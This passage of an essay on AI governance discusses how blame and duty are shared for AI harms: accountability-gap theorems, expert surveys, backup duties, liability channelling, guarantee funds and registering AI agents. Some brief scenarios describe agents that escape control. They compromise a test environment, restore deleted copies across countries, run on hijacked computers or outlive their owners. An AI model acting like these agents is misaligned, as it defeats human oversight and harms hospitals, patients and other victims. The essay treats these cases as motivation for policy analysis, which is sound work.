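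Rules like these close the gap by making several people responsible at once. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that shared responsibility, too, can be avoided only in an elected dictatorship, and that with two parties, one must be a dictator. So an organisation that wants several people to be able to stop a release has to accept that they will share the blame for that release. This is an acceptable drawback as long as the organisation checks that each of them is still paying attention.

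### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim a stronger result. They say that once AI agents are autonomous enough, no system can properly divide responsibility among individuals, however good its audits are. Their theorem concerns loops in which people and AI agents keep responding to one another, and it sets four conditions:

- A party is responsible only if it helped to cause the outcome.
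- Its share of responsibility can't exceed the probability it could have given to the outcome, knowing its own action.
- At least one party has a share that isn't trivial.
- The shares add up to 100%.

Each agent gets an autonomy score between 0 and 1, which is the product of how much the agent acts outside human approval and how independent its beliefs are from its supervisor's. Suppose the lowest score in a loop of three parties is 0.7. The theorem's assumptions then imply that there are outcomes of the loop that no party can predict with more than 30% probability, so each party can bear at most 30% of the responsibility for them. Together they can bear at most 90%, which leaves at least 10% that nobody bears. In general, the conditions conflict when the lowest score exceeds 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of parties in the smallest such loop. For three parties, that threshold is about 0.67.

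The arithmetic is right, but the second condition is implausible. If a drunk driver has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing someone on the way home, and does, the condition implies that he can bear at most 0.1% of the responsibility for the death. Nobody else bears anything close to the other 99.9%, so most of the responsibility falls on no one, even though no AI is involved. The test in negligence law is whether a risk was foreseeable and worth guarding against, not whether the harm was probable. Most catastrophes that worry AI developers are improbable in any given release, so the condition would excuse almost everyone in these cases.

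The other half of Tibebu and Shemtaga's result is that a proper division always exists below the threshold. Their proof assumes that the parties' probabilities add up to at least 100%, which isn't true for rare harms, so the proof doesn't cover them.

The theorem depends heavily on two other assumptions. The first is that nobody outside the loop causally affects the outcome. This leaves out the developer who trained the agent and the manager who connected it to the others, although they may be the best people to hold responsible. The second is that shares of responsibility add up to 100%, which they needn't. If two people together push a stranger off a bridge, each is fully to blame. Courts can likewise make each of several companies liable for a whole loss, as Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge.

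They have tested the theorem only on invented systems. Their examples of a hospital and a trading firm score 0.175 and 0.621, both below the threshold, and a trading system crosses it only after they raise its agents' autonomy. They also generated 3,000 random systems, but they say this checks the model's consistency, not whether it fits real systems. The theorem does show that dividing blame by what each party could predict will sometimes leave blame unassigned. That is a good reason not to adopt such a rule, but it doesn't affect what the parties owed before the harm.

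### What the experts think

Many experts want more than one party to carry the main responsibility. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Only 214 of the experts completed all three rounds.

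The experts rated how responsible each type of party was for addressing 24 risks, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("primarily"). Developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies, such as governments, regulators and standards organisations, had median ratings of 4 or 5 for most risks. Members of the public and others affected by AI mostly got 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable. For most risks, the ratings for developers met the study's test for consensus, which required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to be exactly on it.

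Experts could rate two parties as "primarily responsible" for the same risk, so the results don't show which should act first. The question also combined what a party ought to do, what it is able to do and how much it contributes to the harm. An expert might have given governments a 5 because they should act, and developers a 5 because they cause the problem. The experts were also not a random sample. They chose which risks they knew enough about to rate, and 79% came from Europe or North America.

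Saeri and colleagues think shared responsibility could provide several layers of defence or become an "accountability sink" in which nobody holds it. They warn that developers' and governments' safeguards may weaken together, because competition discourages developers from taking precautions and tempts them to lobby for weaker rules. A government that has given in to that lobbying is a poor backup for the companies that did it, just as a second safety officer adds less protection if he tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

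### One lead and named backups

One compromise is to give each task to one lead party and name others who must act if it doesn't. In the invoice case, the developer would lead on warning customers. If it couldn't show within five days that it had warned them, the evaluator would have to do so, and if the evaluator also failed, the banking regulator would take over. The evaluator would need a list of customers and a contract that let it contact them.

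This arrangement largely solves the volunteer's dilemma, because the parties no longer have to guess what the others will do. The developer knows that it goes first, and on the sixth day the evaluator knows that the developer has failed and that its own turn has come. The arrangement also leaves somebody to blame if nobody warns the bank, since either party could have done so alone. A backup without a deadline would be much less useful, because the evaluator could always say it was still waiting for the developer.

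Sagan's worry remains, since a developer that expects to be rescued may stop trying. The best protection is to penalise it for missing its deadline even if the evaluator gets the warning out in time. Backups should also be likely to fail for different reasons than the lead. An evaluator that depends on the developer for most of its income may be no more willing than the developer to upset customers. (A backup that doesn't exist, or has no power to act, raises further questions about who must step in.)

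Different tasks can have different leads. The developer is the natural lead for fixing a model, while the bank should lead on stopping its own payments. Some tasks have no natural lead. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that interacting AI agents from different organisations can fail in ways that no single organisation's controls can reach. Making one of those organisations responsible for preventing such failures would give it a duty it couldn't perform. It could still owe a smaller duty, such as watching for trouble and calling the others together, but only if the others had agreed in advance to take part.

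## What follows when no official can discharge the duty

A plan with one lead and named backups works only if the last backup exists and can act. The banking regulator was the last backup in that plan. It could warn the banks, but it couldn't repair the model or make a foreign developer repair it. If the developer went bankrupt, there might be no one responsible for the repair.

### Five ways a post can fail

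- No post exists. On 5 July 2026 OpenAI was dealing with agents that had compromised part of its test environment, but no American official had the job of taking such a report and warning other developers.
- The post lacks power. The UK AI Security Institute may learn that a company is about to release a dangerous model, but it can't delay the release.
- Several posts share the power. Suppose an agent runs on servers in three countries and restores any copy that somebody deletes. Each country's regulator can switch off a third of it, so it survives unless all three act at once.
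- The post lapses. An AI regulator's board might need three members to issue an order and have only two. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from American federal employees, lacked a quorum from January 2017 to March 2022.
- The system has no controller. If thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights, none of them can withdraw the others' copies. An agent can also outlive its operator. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and causes harm years after its owner has died.

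A legislature can create a missing post, strengthen a weak one, put one official in charge of a divided task, or appoint deputies. But none of these changes would let an official control model weights that other people have already downloaded.

### The sceptical argument

Suppose an agent with no owner is breaking into hospitals' computers. A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. A duty to stop the agent must belong to some person or organisation.
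2. Nobody can have a duty to do what they can't do.
3. No person or organisation can stop this agent.
4. So nobody has a duty to stop it.
5. Patients have a right to have it stopped only if somebody has a duty to stop it.
6. So the patients have no such right.

Most philosophers accept step 2, usually stated as "ought implies can". Step 3 is easier to question, because what people can do may change over time. An official who can't stop the agent today might be able to next year if someone gives her the authority, and those who could give it to her may have a duty to do so now.

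The argument also applies only to the whole task. A cloud company may be able to delete the copies on its own servers, and a hospital can disconnect its records from the internet. Neither action would stop the agent everywhere, but step 4 doesn't excuse the company or the hospital from doing what it can.

Finally, some parties make themselves unable to act. A developer that published a dangerous model's weights can't recall them, just as a debtor who has gambled away his money can't repay his debt. This inability may end the developer's duty to stop the model, but it broke an earlier duty by publishing, and it owes the patients whatever repair it can still provide. The sceptic is right only if nobody can do any part of the task or make it possible, and nobody is to blame for that inability.

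### Whether a right can exist before anyone has the duty

Steps 5 and 6 resemble a well-known objection by Onora O'Neill. According to *The Claimability Condition*, she holds that a person has a right to something only if it is clear enough who she can claim it against. A right not to be tortured meets this condition because everyone must refrain from torture. A right to food doesn't until some institution settles who must supply the food. The philosopher Cristián Rettig has defended the objection, most recently in *Defending the "claimability objection" from non-conventional arguments* (2022).

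Safety from AI involves both a right to non-interference and a right to protection against interference. Collins points out in *The Claims and Duties of Socioeconomic Human Rights* that people can claim non-interference from everyone, but protection is expensive and no single party can give it to everybody. A patient can demand that OpenAI keep its AI agents out of her hospital, but it is less clear whom she can ask for protection against other people's agents. If an AI agent has no owner, she can ask only for protection, because no person is interfering with her.

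Collins sets three conditions for a claimable human right. Some agent must owe each person the good in question, so that failing to provide it wrongs her. This duty can't depend on particular institutions. The person, or someone representing her, must be allowed to use threats or coercion to get what she is owed. Collins concludes that there are no human rights to goods such as food, but that each person has a right to "socioeconomic consideration", which means that every agent must deliberate and act equitably with regard to her access to such goods.

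A similar right to consideration would be modest but useful for AI safety. It wouldn't require every cloud company to keep the patient safe. But a company would violate her right if it ignored a warning about a runaway agent because the hospital wasn't its customer, since it would have given her safety no weight.

Joseph Raz argued instead that a person has a right if some aspect of her well-being is a sufficient reason for holding that others have a duty. That reason can exist before anyone has worked out who has the duty. A baby abandoned at a railway station seems to have a right to care before the authorities decide who will look after her, and her right is part of the reason they must decide.

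The two accounts may be closer than they look. In *Rights, Abstraction, and Correlativity*, Jonker (2017) argues that rights and duties can both be indefinite and still correspond to each other. An example in Finley's *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* (2023) shows how this might work. Two children are drowning, and two people could each save one. Neither child can say which rescuer owes her help, but each plausibly has a right that a rescuer save as many of the children as he safely can. Once one rescuer swims towards one child, it is clear whom the other must save. The patients' right could be indefinite in the same way until a government decides which official must protect them.

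Someone may have a duty to help the patients even if the patients have no right to that help. Valentini (2017), in *There are no natural rights*, argues that every moral right depends on laws, conventions or other positive norms, but she accepts that some duties exist without such norms.

Raz's account seems to better explain why the lack of an official is a failure and not just a misfortune. O'Neill's concern is more practical, since a right is of little use to a patient who can't find out whom to ask.

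### What a duty to organise rescues

The duty to organise survives the sceptical argument, because people can take steps towards a task that none of them can do yet. Collins's example, from before the war that began in 2023, is health care in Gaza. Hamas might not have been able to provide it, because Egypt and Israel controlled which equipment crossed the border. If no single agent could provide adequate care, she thinks, others would have a duty to create one that could. An institution that doesn't exist can't have a duty to create itself, so the duty to create a missing AI agency has to fall on legislators, companies and voters.

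The response to the Conficker worm shows what organising can achieve when nobody responsible controls the software. From November 2008 it infected millions of Windows computers, and nobody had identified its author. Each day the worm generated new web addresses, where infected machines looked for instructions. In early 2009 Microsoft, security firms and the organisations that manage internet addresses formed a working group to register or block those addresses. A later version of the worm generated 50,000 addresses a day. The group largely kept the author from using the infected machines, but it had no authority to clean them, and many stayed infected for years.

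Organising also takes time. The Medicare breach happened in June 2026, and Australia's new law isn't due in Parliament until 2027. Suppose a country needs 18 months to set up an AI agency, and the chance of a serious accident is 2% a month. The chance of at least one accident before the agency opens is 1 − 0.98¹⁸, or about 30%. If developers halve the monthly risk in the meantime, that chance falls to about 17%. A developer that campaigns for the agency but leaves its own test agents connected to the internet has helped with organising but neglected precautions it could take alone.

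Other people's refusal to help can weaken the duty to organise. Valentini, in *The Natural Duty of Justice in Non-Ideal Circumstances*, argues that justice demands less of individuals as more people fail to do their part in building just institutions. On her view, justice doesn't require people to do their share if doing it would foreseeably achieve nothing. She also thinks it doesn't require them to do more than their fair share unless something like a contract or a role obliges them to. Beneficence may still require people to help, but those who need the help can't demand it as something owed to them.

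Valentini writes about poverty, but a developer could use her argument to claim that it no longer has to help build an agency if Congress won't act and its rivals won't cooperate. That reasoning could excuse a small bank with no influence. It doesn't excuse the developer from making its own models safe, because a company that exposes strangers to danger owes them more than generosity. The developer should also be slow to call its efforts pointless, since a proposal that fails this year may pass after the next accident.

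### Whether a failed duty reverts to everyone

If a doctor in Robert Goodin's hospital example died, her patients wouldn't lose their claim to treatment, and the hospital would have to find them another doctor. Similarly, Goodin said that refugees whose own states won't protect them become the responsibility of all states. On this view, a fallback duty is what remains of the general duty when the party assigned to it fails.

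However, a duty that reverts to everyone brings back the volunteer's dilemma, because each party can wait for the others. Refugee law partly solves this by requiring the state a refugee has reached to act first. Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, that state generally can't send her back to a place where her life or freedom would be in danger. This applies even if the state has already taken in many others and states have not yet agreed how to share refugees among themselves.

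An equivalent rule for AI would require whoever finds a danger to act until someone better placed takes over. The evaluator that found the flaw in the invoice case would have to warn the bank, and a cloud company that noticed a runaway agent on its servers would have to cut it off.

The refugee system also shows the risk of giving a duty to whoever is closest to the problem. Developing countries hosted 86% of the world's refugees at the end of 2014, according to the UN refugee agency, largely because they were nearby. Richer states therefore have a reason to keep refugees from reaching their borders. Similarly, an evaluator that had to deal with everything it found might stop looking. So the finder's duty should be small, such as warning a named recipient and taking any quick steps within its power. The developer should reimburse the cost.

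### Doing more than a fair share

Suppose five AI companies agree to repair 100 dangerous flaws in software they all use, with each taking 20. Two then do nothing, which leaves 40 unrepaired. The other three could fix these too, but they have already done what they promised.

David Miller discusses cases like this in *Taking up the slack* (2013), including fishing quotas and targets for cutting emissions. He thinks the three companies have done everything justice requires, and that only the two shirkers are responsible for the rest. The three may still have a humanitarian duty to do more, but it would be wrong to force them. Liam Murphy reached a similar conclusion about beneficence, which he saw as a shared duty. Each person owes only the share she would owe if everyone else complied.

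Kugelberg and Stemplowska, in *Partial Compliance Theory*, test these views on a version of Peter Singer's drowning-child example. Ten children are drowning, and ten adults stand on the shore, any of whom could save them all. Nine adults walk away. If a fallen tree had blocked the nine instead, the tenth would clearly have to save as many children as she could at reasonable cost. It is hard to see why the children should have a weaker claim to rescue because the nine were selfish. (Murphy allows that his principle may not apply to some special emergencies, and Miller's humanitarian duty would cover them.)

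Zofia Stemplowska would instead divide the task again whenever someone drops out. If five adults leave, each of the others must save two children. Murphy's view requires fixing everyone's share at a particular moment, which is arbitrary if people reach the pond at different times. And if one adult saves all ten children, the other nine would apparently still have a duty to save one each, which is odd. If their duties disappear because she did more than her share, then what each person owes depends on what others do, and so could also increase when others do less.

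Dividing the 40 flaws again would give each of the three remaining companies 13 or 14 more. That is unfair, but Anja Karnein argues that the unfairness gives them a complaint against the shirkers and doesn't reduce what they owe the people at risk. Finley agrees, and calls what the shirkers do "burden dumping", which wrongs both the people they should have protected and the companies that have to do the extra work. If each repair costs $50,000, the three companies spend an extra $2m in total, and each shirker should pay back $1m.

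Finley gives a real example from the Mediterranean. After more than 300 migrants died in a shipwreck near the Italian island of Lampedusa in 2013, Italy used its navy to rescue people at sea, then asked the rest of the EU to help with the cost. Italy could have a duty to save people and also a fair complaint against countries that left it to pay.

L. Jonathan Cohen worried that people will be more tempted to shirk if they know others will do their share for them. Finley replies that the shirkers are still in the wrong, but admits that this doesn't answer the psychological worry. A penalty could reduce the temptation for companies, and for a lead party that expects its backup to rescue it.

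Karnein and Finley seem right about urgent dangers, as long as the extra work isn't too burdensome. Miller's view is more persuasive when delay does little harm, because there is time to make the shirkers do their share.

In *Filling Collective Duty Gaps*, however, Collins thinks it makes sense to talk of taking up slack only within a group agent, such as a company or a state. Members of a looser group, such as "polluters", may have demanding duties, but in her view they aren't taking on burdens that belong to other members. The five companies might qualify as a group agent if their agreement created a body that could decide who repairs what.

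Collins mainly discusses what she calls a collective duty gap, in which a group causes harm that needs a remedy but no member did enough harm to owe one. In 1979 an Air New Zealand plane crashed into Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing 257 people. The official inquiry mainly blamed the airline's administrative procedures, not the people who made the mistake. Collins argues that members can still owe a remedy because they have committed to one another to pursue the ends that led to the harm. On that view, a laboratory's staff may have to help repair the damage their model does even if none of them made a serious mistake.

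Collins doesn't think wealth or benefit can properly fill the gap. A rival airline that was richer and gained passengers after the crash still wouldn't owe support to the victims' families. Likewise, a developer that gains customers after a competitor's accident doesn't thereby owe compensation. The rival's ability matters much more if the danger is still spreading and only the rival can stop it. She accepts that commitments won't fill every gap. They would do little about a model that anonymous people have downloaded and retrained, since those people may never have made any joint commitment.

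### Systems without a controller

An agent without an owner may still have a host. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that pays for its own servers, so some company must be renting them to it. That company may know nothing about what the agent is doing, but it can switch the agent off once somebody alerts it. This case still lacks someone who will notice the harm and trace it to the host.

Downloaded weights are harder to deal with, because people can run them on their own machines. Cloud companies can refuse to host a version known to be dangerous, and software makers can repair the flaws it exploits. The developer can help both by telling them what the model can do. But these measures protect against particular uses, and the model remains available for others.

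An agent might also run on computers it has broken into, whose owners don't know it is there. In a similar case in April 2021, the FBI, with a court's permission, removed malicious code that hackers had left on hundreds of American computers running Microsoft's email software. It didn't ask the owners first, and it left them to repair the flaw that had let the hackers in. A government could use the same approach against an escaped agent, but it would need the legal power beforehand and other countries' help to reach machines abroad.

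### Channelling liability to one operator

The law can compensate victims without finding out who was at fault. If a nuclear reactor fails, for example, the cause may lie with the operator, the designer or any of dozens of suppliers. The main international conventions on nuclear liability generally make the operator alone liable to the victims, even if a supplier made the mistake, which lawyers call channelling.

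The United States gets a similar result through insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act, victims can sue a supplier, but the operator's insurance pays. Each site must have $500m of private insurance. If the damage exceeds that, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166m per reactor, in yearly instalments of no more than about $25m. Together these provide roughly $16bn. If that isn't enough, Congress has to decide what else to do.

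The company that runs an AI model would be the equivalent of the plant's operator. Channelling would suit cases like the Irregular breaches, because victims could claim from Anthropic or Meta without having to find out who left the internet connection open. Pooling the cost would also give each developer a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety.

Six frontier developers would each have to contribute about $2.7bn to match the American nuclear pool of about $16bn, and even that might cover only a small part of the damage from a disaster. In 2016 Japan's government put the total cost of the Fukushima disaster at ¥21.5tn, then about $190bn. Placing all liability on the operator would also spare a careless contractor from paying, unless the operator could recover the money from it. And if nobody officially runs the model, there is no operator to hold liable.

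### Guarantee funds for untraced wrongdoers

If a driver in Britain injures someone and flees, the victim can claim from the Motor Insurers' Bureau. EU law requires every member state to have a similar body. Insurers set up the British bureau in 1946 and fund it through a levy, which they pass on to their customers, so careful drivers pay for careless ones. But they know this in advance, and each pays only a little. This removes much of Miller's objection to making people do the share that others have left undone, because the extra cost becomes part of everyone's fair share.

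A levy on developers and cloud companies could pay for a similar fund for victims of copied models and agents without owners. Unlike channelling, the fund wouldn't need an identifiable operator. But its administrators would have trouble deciding which claims to accept. An injured pedestrian can usually show that a vehicle hit her, but a company whose database was stolen may not be able to show that an AI agent rather than a human hacker took it.

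Fraud is another problem. To limit it, EU law lets motor funds refuse claims for property damaged by an untraced vehicle, unless someone also suffered a significant injury. An AI fund with the same rule would turn away most hacking victims, since they typically lose data or money. Without that rule, the fund would probably have to investigate claims, which would make it slower and more expensive.

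### Registering agents or making them legal persons

Leibo and colleagues take their model from maritime law. A shipowner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the victims. They suggest courts could similarly seize an AI agent's operating funds or "arrest" its core software. They treat legal personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that lawmakers can separate, so an agent could face sanctions without being able to vote. They don't claim that such an agent is conscious.

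The comparison with ships has limits. A ship is valuable and can be in only one port at a time. An agent with $40,000 in its account that causes a $3m loss could repay little more than 1% of it, and seizing one copy might leave others running. Arresting a ship also puts pressure on its owner to appear in court, and this agent has no owner. Worse, a company could make a risky agent a legal person, give it almost no money and let it take the blame. (Leibo and his three co-authors work at Google DeepMind, and developers could benefit if liability moved to agents.)

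Registration seems more useful, and it doesn't require personhood. Leibo and colleagues want agents to have an "address", which could be an entry with a trusted authority or a cryptographic identity. A government could require each registered agent to have insurance and a named human contact, and could forbid cloud and payment companies from serving unregistered ones. Anyone who noticed a problem would then know whom to warn. If the contact died and nobody renewed the registration, the cloud company would have to switch the agent off. None of this would work against an agent running on a criminal's own computer.

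| Legal substitute | Preventing harm | Stopping it | Giving notice | Repairing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channelling to one operator | Partly, since the operator and its insurers want fewer accidents | No | No | Compensation up to a limit |
| Guarantee fund | Very little | No | No | Compensation, even if nobody finds the culprit |
| Registration | Partly, if it requires safety checks | Yes, on hosts that obey the rules | Yes, through the named contact | Compensation, if it requires insurance |
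| Legal personhood | Very little | Only the copies a court can reach | Only if it comes with an address | Compensation up to the agent's own funds |

None of these substitutes corrects the flaw that let the harm happen. If a model's developer has gone out of business, someone else has to correct it and needs access to the model. A regulator could require developers to deposit their weights and technical records with a trusted third party, as some software customers already require for source code, so that another company could make the repair. The deposit would be a tempting target for thieves.
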